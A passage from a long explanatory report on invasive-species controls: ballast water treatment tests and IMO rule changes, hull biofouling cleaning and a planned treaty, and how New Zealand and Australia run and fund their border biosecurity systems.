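| Valleyfield, Quebec | 20 | 4,762 | 3 |
| Toronto, Ontario | 20 | 25,159 | 1 |
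| Lévis, Quebec | 20 | 2,598 | 1 |
| Oakville, Ontario | 20 | 22,117 | 0 |
| Oshawa, Ontario | 20 | 7,536 | 0 |
| Sorel-Tracy, Quebec | 20 | 9,527 | 0 |

Six discharges were clearly within the limit of 10 organisms per cubic metre and four were clearly above it. The remaining discharge had 12, but its margin of error included the limit, so it was unclear whether it passed. Four failures in 11 is a rate of 36%, but with so few tests the true rate for similar ships could be from about 11% to 69%. Two earlier studies cited by Casas-Monroy and colleagues found failure rates of 50% and 30% for larger organisms.

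In the worst case, the system removed a very large share of the organisms:

1 − 803 / 107,577 ≈ 99.25%

It let through one organism in 134, but to meet the standard it could have let through no more than one in about 10,800.

The ship discharged 837 cubic metres of ballast water while the researchers were sampling. At the measured concentrations, that volume would have contained about 90 million larger organisms without treatment and about 672,000 with it. The D-2 standard allows fewer than 8,370 in the same volume.

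Suppose all the organisms belonged to one alien species, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of founding a population. By the simple formula for arrivals, establishment would be almost certain without treatment, about 49% likely with the treatment the ship achieved, and about 0.8% likely at the D-2 limit. As Casas-Monroy and colleagues point out, treatment removed nearly everything even when ships failed the standard, but the remaining fraction of a percent can still pose most of the risk.

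If exchange at sea had removed 95% of the organisms from this water, about 5,400 per cubic metre would have remained, almost seven times as many as after treatment. Many of those might then have died in the salt water, but the calculation does not account for this.

The results for smaller organisms are less impressive than they look, because the harbour water had at most about 17 times the permitted concentration before treatment, and one sample was already clearly below the limit. For larger organisms, the highest concentration before treatment was more than 10,000 times the limit. Casas-Monroy and colleagues suggest that future research could look at whether the limit for smaller organisms should change.

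### Why some discharges failed

Casas-Monroy and colleagues write that all four failures involved water from Hamilton Harbour, which is rich in nutrients and therefore in plankton. But their table of results lists one of the four, with 293 organisms per cubic metre, as water loaded in the Calumet River. Even so, three of the four Hamilton discharges failed and the fourth was borderline, while six of the seven from other places were clearly within the limit.

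Filter mesh size may also explain the results. All four tests with a 40 or 50 µm mesh, including the borderline case, ended with more than 10 organisms per cubic metre. Six of the seven tests with a 20 µm mesh passed. Some small crustaceans have flexible shells, especially just after moulting, and can squeeze through gaps narrower than their bodies.

Three of the four coarse filters were treating Hamilton water, so the tests can't fully separate the effect of the filter from that of the harbour. But the concentration of organisms in the untreated water doesn't explain the pattern by itself. The Toronto water had a higher concentration than one of the Hamilton samples that failed, yet a system with a fine filter reduced it to one organism per cubic metre. The only fine filter to fail was treating the water with the highest concentration in the study.

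The researchers also fitted a statistical model, in which the number of organisms in the untreated water and the mesh size significantly predicted failure. This adds little, because the model estimated ten quantities from only 11 results, and such a model will fit almost any data. A better test would run coarse and fine filters side by side on the same harbour water.

Some of the apparent failures could come from the counting method. An animal sterilised by ultraviolet light may still move when poked, so it would count as alive although it isn't viable. This could matter most for the ships just above the limit. It is a less convincing explanation for the ship with 803 organisms per cubic metre, which would have met the limit only if the light had sterilised almost 99% of the survivors.

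Crews and equipment were also at fault. On one ship the researchers saw alarms and a sticking valve in the system that neutralises chlorine, and on another the control panel was overheating. On a third, the crew had switched off some ultraviolet lamps to save power while pumping slowly, and the flow then rose, at least occasionally, above what the remaining lamps could treat. Casas-Monroy and colleagues recommend better training and clearer instructions, which would help crews manage the lamps but would not fix a filter that is too coarse.

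Shipowners report similar trouble on a larger scale. A 2025 industry survey by BIMCO, an international shipping association, received answers covering more than 3,200 ships. According to The Shipping Tribune's *Ballast Water*, which carries BIMCO's account, operators described repeated problems with water quality and extra work for crews. In muddy ports and rivers, filters clog, treatment slows, and alarms or shutdowns interrupt loading. Owners have an interest in blaming the water, though an engineer would expect filters to clog in muddy rivers. The survey can't show how often a discharge breaks the limit.

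When a treatment system is blocked, stopping ballast operations also stops the cargo and delays the ship. The IMO's interim guidance allows a crew to bypass the system as a last resort, then exchange the water at sea and treat it before discharge. BIMCO complains that ships can't be sure a port will accept this. At the IMO's spring 2026 meeting, too few governments supported revising the guidance, so BIMCO and others submitted a new proposal for the meeting that began in November.

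### What saltwater flushing did for the Great Lakes

Counts of organisms in discharged water measure propagule pressure but don't show whether fewer species establish. The best evidence on establishment comes from the Great Lakes, where nearly 190 alien species have established over two centuries. According to McGill University's *Stemming the tide of invasive species* (2022), ballast water brought nearly 65% of the invaders recorded there since 1959, when the St Lawrence Seaway opened the lakes to large ocean ships. They include the zebra mussel, the quagga mussel and the round goby, a small bottom-dwelling fish.

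The United States had required ships with ballast to exchange it before entering the Great Lakes since 1993, but new species kept appearing. One weakness was that most ocean ships arrived full of cargo and officially carried no ballast. Their tanks still held some water and mud that the pumps couldn't reach. As the ships unloaded, they took on lake water, which mixed with this residue. They then discharged the mixture at a later port in the lakes.

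Canada closed this gap in 2006 and the United States followed in 2008. Ships now have to flush even their "empty" tanks with seawater in the open ocean before entering the Seaway. Flushing washes out some of the organisms, and the salt kills many of the freshwater species that remain. Compliance is also easy to check, because inspectors can measure the salinity of a tank's water within minutes, whereas a D-2 test needs a laboratory.

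In their 2022 paper *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion in the world's largest freshwater ecosystem*, Anthony Ricciardi and Hugh MacIsaac report that people discovered a newly established species every six to seven months between 1959 and the mid-2000s. Since 2008 the rate has been 85% lower, or about one species every three and a half years.

Over 13 years, the old rate would have produced about 24 discoveries and the new rate about four. If discoveries occur independently, a drop that large would happen by chance less than one time in a million. The timing of the drop is consistent with an effect of the flushing rules.

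However, flushing is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If ballast water had brought 65% of the 24 species, other pathways would have brought about eight. Even a perfect ballast rule would then have left about eight discoveries in 13 years, but only four were made. Ballast may have brought more than its usual share just before the rules, or other pathways may have become safer. Chance could also explain the difference, because an average of eight would produce four or fewer about 10% of the time.

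Discoveries could fall because fewer species arrived or because biologists searched less. If biologists had cut back their surveys after 2008, they would have found fewer species from every pathway, including those that flushing doesn't affect, such as aquarium pets and live bait. A similar fall in discoveries from those pathways would therefore suggest less searching, or improvements in other controls.

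The delay between a species' arrival and its discovery can't explain the fall by itself. If arrivals and searching had stayed constant, discoveries would have too, however long the delay. The delay should have hidden some of the benefit at first, because species that arrived before 2006 would have continued to turn up. It does make counts for the most recent years uncertain, since a species that arrived last year may go unnoticed for a decade.

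Ricciardi and MacIsaac conclude that ballast regulation was the main cause of the decline, though they accept that other factors may have contributed. Ricciardi rejects another explanation, that the lakes had run out of new invaders because the species most likely to arrive had already done so. He points out that Europe has many more invasive freshwater species that ships could carry and that would almost certainly thrive in the lakes. A gradual shortage of candidates would also be more likely to cause a slow decline than an abrupt one.

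This is strong evidence for flushing the tanks of ships bound for fresh water, but it doesn't test the D-2 standard, which became compulsory for all ships only in 2024. Flushing would also work less well between two saltwater ports, such as Rotterdam and New York, because organisms from one can often tolerate the ocean water used to flush them out. Ships on those routes need treatment that kills these salt-tolerant organisms.

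Exchange and treatment can also be combined. If exchange removed 95% of the organisms from the worst Hamilton ship, and treatment removed the same share of the rest as it did in the test, about 40 per cubic metre would remain instead of 803. The ship would still break the limit, but salt would probably kill some of the remaining organisms.

### The no-penalty rule and the 2026 amendments

The IMO expected some approved systems to fail in practice. In 2017 its Marine Environment Protection Committee set up an "experience-building phase", according to the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, which surveys and certifies ships. During this phase, governments collect data on how the convention is working. Governments also agreed not to penalise a ship solely because its treated water exceeds the D-2 limit, as long as the ship has an approved system that the crew has maintained and operated properly.

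The case for this rule is that an owner who bought a government-approved system in good faith shouldn't pay for a fault in its design. Owners who feared fines might also have delayed installing systems or refused to let researchers aboard. But the rule weakens the incentive to fix a system that meets the paperwork requirements and still discharges too many organisms. An owner who faces no chance of a penalty gains little financially from buying a finer filter.

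In spring 2026 the committee reviewed what governments had learned and approved a package of amendments, as IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026) reports. The package is extensive enough that IMO's *Report Of The Marine Environment Protection Committee On Its Eighty Fourth Session* presents it as a draft revision of the convention's whole annex, which contains the detailed rules. DNV's *IMO MEPC 84*, a briefing from a Norwegian company that certifies ships, lists the main changes:

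- Surveyors would test the discharged water for living organisms at each intermediate and renewal survey.
- Ships that treat ballast with chemicals would also need a yearly test for residues, and exceeding the approved concentration could count as a breach of D-2.
- Surveyors would check that the crew had installed and maintained the system correctly, including the maintenance records.
- Ships would face firmer requirements to report failures promptly and correct them by an agreed date.
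- Ships' certificates would no longer refer to D-1, which the IMO has phased out.

The biological tests are the most important change, because they measure how well a system works in service instead of checking whether the ship has one. They would still be infrequent, since a ship normally has one intermediate and one renewal survey every five years. If a random 36% of a ship's discharges exceeded the limit, two tests would have about a 59% chance of detecting at least one violation.

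However, failures depend partly on where a ship loads its water, and an owner might arrange the test in a port with clear water. In the Great Lakes study, a surveyor who tested only water from outside Hamilton would have found one clear failure in seven. Testing ships after they have loaded in crowded or muddy harbours would reveal more failures. The committee is also working on tougher water conditions and endurance tests for type approval, which could keep weak designs off ships.

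The committee was due to adopt the amendments at its session from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Early coverage, such as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026), focused on the failure to agree on greenhouse gas rules. Adoption of the ballast amendments was still unconfirmed on 5 December.

Forecasts of when the amendments will take effect differ slightly. DNV expects spring 2028. Riviera's *MEPC 83 sets course for stricter ballast water and biosecurity compliance* reports that Mark Riggio, owner of Simplify Ballast, gave June 2028 in a May 2025 webinar. The convention usually gives governments 12 months to object to an amendment, which then takes effect six months later, so adoption in early December 2026 would lead to early June 2028. BIMCO (2026) expects the amendments to start at the same time as the new rules for approving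 treatment systems, which could affect the date. The autumn 2028 date in TheSeaNation's *ICS Driving Practical Ballast Water Outcomes for Global Shipping* is for the end of the wider review, not for these amendments.

If the committee had to postpone adoption to its October 2027 session (dates in The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*), the amendments would take effect in about April 2029 on the same timetable. The no-penalty rule applies until they take effect, so a ship with an approved and well-maintained system can exceed the D-2 limit without a penalty, even by as much as the worst ship from Hamilton.

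## Cleaning hulls: the shipping pathway that ballast rules leave open

A ship that treats its ballast water perfectly can still carry mussels into port on its hull. The ballast convention doesn't cover biofouling, the organisms attached to the hull and other wetted surfaces, and no other treaty limits it. A few governments set their own rules, and the IMO has begun work on a new treaty.

### How organisms settle and travel

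Bacteria and microscopic algae coat a clean underwater surface with slime within days. Barnacles, mussels, tubeworms and seaweeds follow, often within weeks. The slime is called microfouling and the larger organisms macrofouling.

Most ships' hulls have either a paint that slowly releases copper or another poison, or a slippery silicone coating that organisms can't grip firmly. Both work best on a moving ship, because flowing water wears many poisonous paints down to a fresh layer and washes organisms off silicone. So a ship that sits idle in a warm harbour can become fouled even with a good coating, and slow barges tend to carry more growth than fast container ships.

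Coatings also wear out. The best last five years or more if the shipyard applies them correctly, nothing scrapes them and the ship keeps to the speeds and routes they were designed for, according to *Implementation of the 2023 Biofouling Guidelines by ships* (2025), a joint paper from the shipowners' associations ICS, BIMCO, INTERTANKO and INTERCARGO. Ships that regularly move between fresh and salt water collect less growth because few organisms tolerate both.

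Much of the growth is in niche areas, the recesses and fittings where water flows slowly or paint is hard to apply and easily damaged. These include propellers, the tunnels that house sideways thrusters, and sea chests, the boxes in the hull that the ship draws seawater through. A sea chest can also shelter crabs and other animals that don't attach to anything.

Fouling organisms can start an invasion while still attached to the ship, because they can breed while it is in port. A large female blue mussel can release several million eggs in one spawning, far more than the 500,000 or so larger organisms that a big bulk carrier may legally discharge with its ballast. Few of the eggs will survive, but mussels on a hull live close together, so they avoid the shortage of mates that can prevent a few scattered arrivals from establishing a population.

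### Hull or ballast tank?

Estimates of the share of introduced marine species that arrived on hulls vary widely. In a 2010 report for the Australian government, the marine biologists Chad Hewitt and Marnie Campbell linked more than half of the world's introduced marine species to biofouling. New Zealand's biosecurity ministry has attributed about 90% of the country's alien marine species to biofouling. The European pathway trial described earlier recorded hull fouling as a route for 48% of marine and freshwater invertebrates and ballast water for 54%.

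These figures don't show how many species came only on hulls. The two European shares add up to 102%, so at least 2% of the species came by both routes, and as many as 48% could have. The share that came on hulls but not in ballast could therefore be anywhere from zero to 46%.

Researchers usually can't tell whether a particular species arrived in ballast water or on a hull. A mussel, for example, drifts as a larva and attaches to surfaces as an adult, so it could have crossed an ocean either way, and biologists may not find it until years after the ship has left.

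A 2024 assessment by two Norwegian research institutes, SINTEF Ocean and NIVA, listed 82 invasive species that ships' hulls have probably carried. It left out brackish-water species and contained no microorganisms. *Development of a legally binding framework for the control and management* (2024), a proposal for binding rules by Canada, Fiji, Finland, France, Mexico, Norway, Peru and the Republic of Korea, cited the assessment and called the number a vast underestimate. That is plausible, but the list can't show how hulls compare with ballast water, because some of the 82 species may have travelled by both routes.

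### Keeping growth under control

The IMO's voluntary guidelines, first adopted in 2011 and revised in 2023, begin with choosing a coating that suits the ship's speed, routes and time between dry-dockings. Niche areas may need a different coating or a device that prevents growth with chemicals, electric current or ultrasound. Some devices kill organisms but leave them attached, so an inspector may have to tell live mussels from dead ones.

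Each ship should have a biofouling management plan that sets out its coatings, inspection schedule and cleaning methods. It should also have a record book of what the crew did. In a 2024 BIMCO survey, 77% of participants had a plan and 74% regularly inspected the hull and niche areas. Nearly half had changed their practices to follow the guidelines. Operators who answer a survey on biofouling probably take more interest in it than most, so the figures for the world fleet may be lower.

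Divers or remotely operated vehicles inspect the ship underwater, and the 2023 guidelines provide a rating scale:

| Rating | Condition | Surface covered by macrofouling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No visible growth | None |
| 1 | Slime only | None |
| 2 | Light macrofouling | 1–15% |
| 3 | Medium macrofouling | 16–40% |
| 4 | Heavy macrofouling | 41–100% |

Inspectors need to rate each area separately, because an overall percentage can hide heavy fouling in a small area. On a ship with 10,000 square metres of underwater surface, 50 square metres of solid mussels in the sea chests would cover only 0.5% of the total.

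At rating 1, the operator can clean proactively, wiping off slime before larger organisms settle. At rating 2 or higher, the guidelines recommend reactive cleaning, which removes macrofouling. The four associations say most operators clean only reactively, because proactive systems aren't yet available on the scale a mandatory rule would require. According to the associations, divers often do this work with brushes or water jets while the ship is at anchor.

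### When cleaning spreads the problem

Brushing a fouled hull can release live animals into the harbour. Some may spawn when disturbed, and certain sponges, sea squirts and seaweeds can regrow from fragments. Brushes also scrape off paint, which releases copper and tiny plastic particles. Cleaning too hard or too often can damage the coating so that the hull fouls faster.

Cleaning with capture reduces these releases. A typical machine encloses its brushes or jets, sucks up the debris and filters the water before discharging it. Its value depends on how much debris escapes. If a hull carries 100,000 mussels and the machine captures 99%, the other 1,000 end up in the harbour. If the ship sails the next day, leaving the hull uncleaned might be safer.

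Where a hull is cleaned also matters. Removing organisms before the ship leaves the port where they settled on the hull adds little biological risk because they already live there, but cleaning on arrival puts foreign organisms into the water.

Regulators have had little evidence on how well the machines work. The Norwegian Maritime Authority acknowledged "limited knowledge of how effectively different methods" prevent the spread of species in a draft of its hull regulation. BEMA, an industry group, complained that the draft had no rules for handling captured water, filtration capacity or testing manufacturers' claims about capture. A new international standard, ISO 6319, covers cleaning of hulls and niche areas, with and without capture (ISO, 2026). A common method should make results easier to compare, but each port still decides whether to allow cleaning.

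The associations want ships to be allowed to clean proactively, without capturing the debris, anywhere more than 12 nautical miles from land, where they consider the biosecurity risk minimal. This is reasonable for slime removed over the deep ocean. But under the ballast convention, ships should exchange water at least 200 nautical miles from land where possible, and a ship 12 miles out in the southern North Sea may have less than 50 metres of water beneath it. Requiring a minimum depth as well would make the proposal safer.

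### The fuel saving and its limits

Growth on the hull increases drag, so owners have a financial reason to remove it. The eight governments cite an estimate that a bulk carrier in equatorial waters could save a net $6.5 million over five years by cleaning its hull and propeller proactively. At the assumed fuel price of $572.50 a tonne, the saving equals the price of about 2,300 tonnes of fuel a year.

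Most owners would save less than the estimate, which compares proactive cleaning with no cleaning in warm water, where growth is fast. An owner who already cleans when fuel use rises would gain only the difference between that and proactive cleaning. Under many charter contracts, the customer pays for fuel while the owner pays for the coating, so the owner has less incentive to buy a better one.

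Fuel savings also give owners little reason to clean niche areas. Mussels inside a sea chest barely slow the ship, though they may block its cooling water. Owners can save fuel without capturing the material they remove, so the cheapest way to reduce drag may be to brush everything into the harbour. The eight governments expect climate rules for shipping to lead to more frequent cleaning, which could spread more species if nobody regulates the methods.

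The associations favour inspecting ships according to risk rather than at fixed intervals, partly by using data on speed and fuel consumption. That would find a badly fouled hull but could easily miss a sea chest full of organisms. Risk-based inspection would also need other triggers, such as time spent idle.

### National rules

Since May 2018, New Zealand has required arriving ships to have a clean hull. Those staying 21 days or longer may carry only slime and goose barnacles, which live in the open ocean and are unlikely to settle in a harbour. Ships on shorter visits to approved ports may carry small amounts of other growth. Operators can meet the standard by maintaining the ship continually or by cleaning it within 30 days before arrival.

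Breaking the rule can disrupt a voyage. Around New Year 2023, the cruise ship *Viking Orion* missed several stops because of growth on its hull and anchored off South Australia while divers cleaned the hull.

MPI's *BorderSpace* (2026) reports that one of the 39 cruise ships that visited New Zealand in the 2025–26 season failed the biofouling requirements, down from three the season before. That is a failure rate of 2.6%, but with so few ships, the drop could easily be due to chance, and the underlying rate for similar vessels could be anywhere from almost zero to about 13%.

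Cruise ships are also a favourable test. They sail on published schedules, they lose a lot of money if a port turns them away, and 19 of the 20 cruise lines belonged to a government programme that approves and audits their biosecurity systems. The result shows that well-organised operators can meet a strict standard, but it is weak evidence about barges, fishing boats or ships that have been idle for months.

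Since June 2022, Australia has required operators to report before arrival how they manage biofouling, but it sets no general limit on growth. Officials intervene less if the ship has an effective management plan, has cleaned off all biofouling within the previous 30 days or uses another approved method. The reports help officers choose which ships to inspect, provided they are honest and accurate. California has required management plans and record books since 2017.

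Norway's draft goes further than the IMO guidelines. It would require "zero macrofouling" and count niche areas as part of the hull. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS) called this impractical in a draft submission, which the Hong Kong shipowners' association (HKSOA) summarised for its members. ICS wanted Norway to treat niche areas separately and to replace a 24-hour cleaning requirement with timely cleaning before departure. DNV, responding to an earlier version, warned that ships would not have to clean niche areas if "hull" did not include them, even though these areas can carry harmful species to Norway.

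### From guidelines to a treaty

The eight governments argued that the 2023 guidelines would have limited effect while they remained voluntary, and that conflicting national rules would multiply without a treaty. In April 2025, the IMO's environment committee agreed to develop binding rules. The next question was whether to amend an existing treaty or write a new one.

*IMO biofouling regulation*, a page from the marine equipment company Evac, reports that Japan and Norway set out the advantages of adding a clean-hull requirement to the air pollution rules in MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. A separate code would contain the details. MARPOL amendments take effect unless enough governments object, and they would cover most of the world's fleet. South Korea, the United Kingdom and two industry groups preferred a new treaty, partly because it could also regulate cleaning companies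 and the ports that receive their waste.

ICS agreed, arguing in its *Comments on the potential form of the legally binding framework* (2025) that MARPOL covers harmful discharges, that an existing treaty on hull coatings covers only the substances in them, and that combining biofouling with ballast water would cause confusion. A technical sub-committee recommended a separate treaty in February 2026, and the environment committee accepted the recommendation at its meeting from 27 April to 1 May, as IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) reports.

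### What the treaty should require

Norway has proposed that ships carry a management plan, a record book and an international certificate, and normally stay at or below a fouling rating of 1. If fouling exceeded the agreed limit, cleaners would have to capture the material they removed. Governments would test and approve cleaning systems, and ports would have to accept the waste.

Shipowners doubt that ships can meet such a limit everywhere. ICS's *Comments on the application of goal-based standards* (2025) lists three obstacles: ships can't keep niche areas completely free of macrofouling, few places offer cleaning with capture, and the IMO has no power over port permits. ICS wants governments to agree on goals and check that ships can achieve them before anyone drafts detailed rules. It objects to Canada's plan to start by looking for gaps in the existing guidelines, because governments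 might then assume that every gap needs a new obligation.

ICS says the ballast convention's ambition sometimes outpaced technology, and it warns against repeating this. But the Great Lakes tests found that treatment removed more than 99% of the larger organisms even on ships that exceeded the limit, so a demanding standard can achieve a lot before every ship can meet it. The case for leniency is stronger for niche areas, because SINTEF Ocean and NIVA also concluded that these areas need better cleaning technology. Rules could permit a higher rating for niche areas on existing ships and set a date for tightening it, which would avoid exempting them permanently.

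Port capacity is a harder problem. If only a few ports allow cleaning, ships will have to queue or make detours. Dry docks are a poor substitute because owners commonly book them three to six months ahead. The eight governments reply that a clear timetable would encourage companies to offer cleaning. The associations want rules phased in as capacity grows. Both arguments have merit, because cleaning companies need assured demand before they invest, but ships can't use cleaning services until they are available. A fixed start date several years ahead would give companies time to expand, but ports would also have to issue the permits.

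Under the IMO's terms of reference, the draft treaty is due by the committee's 89th session, planned for summer 2029. Governments must then adopt the treaty, and enough of them must ratify it for it to take effect. The ballast convention took 13 years from adoption to taking effect, and the IMO's ship recycling convention took 16. On those timetables, a biofouling treaty adopted in 2030 would take effect in 2043 or 2046, unless governments set an easier threshold for ratification.

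## Building a national system: New Zealand and Australia

Every control described so far lets some pests through, so a country is better protected when it uses several in sequence. A border officer can find a beetle that survived heat treatment overseas, and a trap near the port can catch the offspring of one the officer missed. New Zealand and Australia are the best-known examples of countries that run such controls as one system before, at and after the border.

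### The laws

New Zealand divides the work between two laws. The Biosecurity Act 1993 deals mainly with pests that arrive by accident and pests already in the country. Goods that might carry a pest, such as mangoes, can enter only if they meet an import health standard, which sets out the ministry's conditions for that type of product. If no standard covers a product, nobody may import it, so the rule works like a permitted list. The Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 covers deliberate introductions and contains the 1998 cutoff described earlier. Someone who wants to release a wasp to control mango pests, for example, needs approval under this act.

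Many imports go first to a transitional facility, an approved site where businesses hold goods until officials clear them. New Zealand has more than 3,500 of these, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *The BorderSpace* (2026). Officers audit them, sometimes without warning, and the facilities' trained workers see inside many containers that officers never open. In March 2026, a worker near Taupō found a dead snake and what looked like stink bugs in a container. The worker followed the ministry's instructions to put the goods back and secure the container until officers arrived from Hamilton.

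Australia puts most of its national controls into one law, the *Biosecurity Act 2015* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2025), which covers imported goods, ships and aircraft, ballast water, pests already in the country and emergencies. Imported goods come under "biosecurity control" when they enter Australian territory. The government can ban a product or admit it on conditions, such as a permit or a treatment. Illegal importers risk up to ten years in prison and a fine of A$1.6 million, according to *Taking strong action on biosecurity in 2026* (Minister for Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry, 2026).

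An Australian business with an "approved arrangement" may carry out some biosecurity work itself. Like New Zealand's transitional facilities, these arrangements let a limited number of officers cover far more cargo, but they make the government depend on the businesses' records. In 2019 the Inspector-General of Biosecurity found that Australia's agriculture department needed better data from the businesses, because many goods passed through without an officer examining them.

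### Australia's "very low" risk target

The Australian act defines the country's appropriate level of protection as a high level that aims to reduce risks "to a very low level, but not to zero". The agriculture department, DAFF, explains that a zero-risk approach would mean no imports.

When a trading partner asks to sell Australia a new fruit, DAFF analysts estimate how likely each of its pests is to enter, establish and spread. They also rate the harm each pest would do, from "negligible" to "extreme". Together these ratings give the unrestricted risk, the risk if Australia took no precautions. If that is above "very low", the analysts look for ways to reduce it. DAFF's *How we conduct a plant import risk analysis* lists options such as buying only from areas known to be free of the pest, combining precautions along the supply chain, and using treatments such as irradiation. If nothing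 reduces the risk enough, Australia can refuse the fruit.

A very low risk from each pest can still add up to regular incursions. Suppose 500 pests could reach the country, and controls keep each one's chance of establishing to one in a thousand a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one establishes in a given year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 39%

On average, a new pest would establish every two years even if every control worked as intended, so an incursion does not prove that officials failed. But Australia states its target in words rather than as a number, so nobody can compare the number of incursions with the number the government was prepared to accept, and officials can describe almost any incursion as residual risk.

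Environmental groups have a different complaint about the target. In a joint submission, the Invasive Species Council's *National biosecurity reform priorities* (2026), they ask the government to improve how it interprets the target for the environment. Harm to wildlife has no market price, so analysts can easily undervalue it.

### How a shipment of mangoes gets into New Zealand

New Zealand imports more than 2,600 tonnes of fresh mangoes a year, mostly from Australia, Peru, Mexico, India and Vietnam. The main worry is fruit flies, which lay their eggs inside the fruit. A legal shipment goes through these layers:

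1. The ministry's import health standard sets the conditions before anyone ships the fruit.
2. The exporter has the mangoes irradiated or heated to deal with any larvae, and officials in the exporting country certify the shipment.
3. The importer declares the shipment, and New Zealand staff called target evaluators help decide which arrivals need a closer look.
4. Officers check the documents and may inspect a sample.
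5. Traps around ports and cities may catch any flies that still get through, and a public hotline takes reports of unusual insects.
6. If a fly turns up, government and growers carry out a response they have planned together.

Inspection can't replace treatment, because a small larva deep inside a mango is almost invisible from outside. Irradiation also complicates inspection because it can leave larvae alive but unable to become breeding adults, so an officer who finds a live larva in irradiated fruit can't tell by looking whether the treatment failed.

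The layers are much weaker if one event can defeat several of them. At 300 grams each, 2,600 tonnes is about 8.7 million mangoes. If one mango in a hundred contained a single larva and treatment stopped 99.99% of the larvae, about nine dangerous larvae would reach New Zealand in a year. If another 8,700 mangoes, 0.1% as many, arrived untreated in parcels declared as clothing, they would bring about 87 larvae, ten times as many as all the legal fruit.

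The numbers are invented, but false declarations do occur, as the ministry found with Indian mangoes in 2026. A single false declaration can let goods bypass the treatment, the certificate and the planned inspection. The ministry has therefore asked workers at transitional facilities to watch for packages that smell sweet, have air holes or weigh more than expected.

### How strict a country may be

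The WTO dispute over New Zealand apples, described earlier, tested how much caution trade law allows. Australia lost over its risk assessment but kept its right to aim for very low risk.

One problem was how Australia's analysts converted words into probabilities. They gave an event of "negligible" likelihood a probability between zero and one in a million, with every value in that range equally likely, so the average was one in two million. If 100 million apples arrived in a year and the estimate applied to each apple, the model would predict 50 such events a year. The WTO panel found that this method overstated the risk of events that would almost certainly not happen.

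New Zealand didn't win every point. It argued that Australia could manage fire blight by accepting only mature apples without symptoms. The panel agreed, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding because the panel had not properly established that this alternative would meet Australia's level of protection.

A country may set very strict rules, but it needs enough scientists to justify each measure. It also has to assess exporters' requests reasonably quickly, because a product that waits years for an assessment is in practice banned without one. New Zealand runs the same risk by requiring an import health standard for a product. In *Reform Of Import Health Systems Begins* (July 2025), the country's biosecurity minister, Andrew Hoggard, announced a programme to write these standards faster.

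### Who pays

Australia's national government spent A$868.2 million on biosecurity in 2024–25, according to DAFF's *Biosecurity funding and expenditure report 2024‒25* (2025). Almost half supported work at the border. More than a quarter paid for things that serve every layer, such as data systems. The plans in the 2025–26 budget shifted more of the cost from taxpayers to users:

| Source of funds | 2024–25 budget (A$ million) | 2028–29 plan (A$ million) |
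|---|---|---|
| Mostly fees and charges | 423.1 (48%) | 515.7 (58%) |
| Government appropriations | 462.6 (52%) | 373.3 (42%) |
| Total | 885.7 | 889.0 |

The total barely changes over four years, even before inflation, while the work is growing quickly. The number of cargo consignments rose 24.8% in 2024–25 alone, almost entirely because of goods worth less than A$1,000. Since October 2024, importers have paid 36 cents for each of these low-value consignments, a cost taxpayers used to cover. The postal service pays a fixed A$15.3 million a year for checks on international mail, which cost A$27.3 million in 2024–25. Staffing is also a limit, as the department spent less than its budget and says this was mainly because it had difficulty recruiting.

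The government also tried to charge farmers. DAFF's *Biosecurity Protection Levy* argued that producers benefit considerably from Australia's freedom from many pests and should make a modest extra contribution. The levy was part of a package worth more than A$1 billion over four years. The bills passed the lower house in March 2024, but farm groups opposed them, and the Senate removed them from its agenda on 12 February 2025 without passing them (Australian Government, 2026). Fruitnet's *Controversial tax axed following widespread opposition from industry* reports that growers' groups welcomed the decision but still wanted secure funding for biosecurity.

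There is a fair case for asking farmers to pay for protection that benefits them, but a levy on them does nothing to discourage risky imports. A charge on importers can discourage those imports if it is higher for riskier goods. The flat 36-cent charge raises money but gives careless sellers no reason to change. Importers also have grounds to question what they already pay, because an audit in July 2026 found that the department couldn't show that many of its charges reflected the minimum efficient cost of the service (Nason 2026, *Audit finds DAFF unable to show biosecurity charges align with minimum efficient*).

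In New Zealand, arriving travellers pay a border levy, and importers pay for many of the services they use. The country had 476 quarantine officers in mid-2026, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *The BorderSpace* (2026), and its auditors were about to take over checks on nearly 300 containment facilities, such as zoos and quarantine stations.

Both countries share the cost of biosecurity emergencies with farm industries. New Zealand set up its government/industry agreement through amendments to the Biosecurity Act in 2012. Industries that sign share the decisions and costs of preparing for and responding to incursions, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Regulatory Impact Statement 5 Readiness and response*. The agreement's weakness is that an industry can benefit from a response without signing.

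Australia has separate cost-sharing agreements for animal diseases, plant pests and environmental pests. These set the cost shares in advance, so nobody has to negotiate them while the pest spreads. A committee of the parties that pay approves each response. The national government can cover an industry's share at first and recover it later, usually through a levy on producers. In November 2025, Australia had 17 cost-shared responses under way, at a cost of more than A$1 billion, according to a DAFF summary of a national forum.

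These agreements work best for a pest that threatens a crop and can still be eradicated. In *National Biosecurity Reforms* (2026), the National Farmers' Federation complains that they don't cover surveillance, containment or long-term management, which governments fund case by case. It also objects that environment departments contribute too little, so farmers in effect subsidise the protection of wildlife.

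### Border failures or accepted risks?

The Inspector-General distinguishes border breaches from incursions, which news reports often confuse. In a breach, a pest has passed the border but is still in or on the goods that brought it, while in an incursion it has moved to new hosts. Australia's three khapra beetle cases were breaches, and officials eradicated each infestation within two years, before it reached the grain industry.

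An incursion is a border failure if somebody neglected the rules or the rules rested on a poor assessment. If everyone did their job and the pest was one of the few bound to get through, it is residual risk. Often nobody can tell which it was, because nobody knows how the pest arrived.

The clearest failure was the arrival of Psa, a bacterial disease of kiwifruit vines that growers found in New Zealand's main kiwifruit district in November 2010. Growers sued the government. In 2018 the High Court found that the disease had probably come in with kiwifruit pollen from China and that officials had been negligent in allowing such imports. On this account, officials made the mistake in the import rules, before the shipment reached the border. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the government was not liable, and the government settled with the growers for NZ$40 million in 2021.

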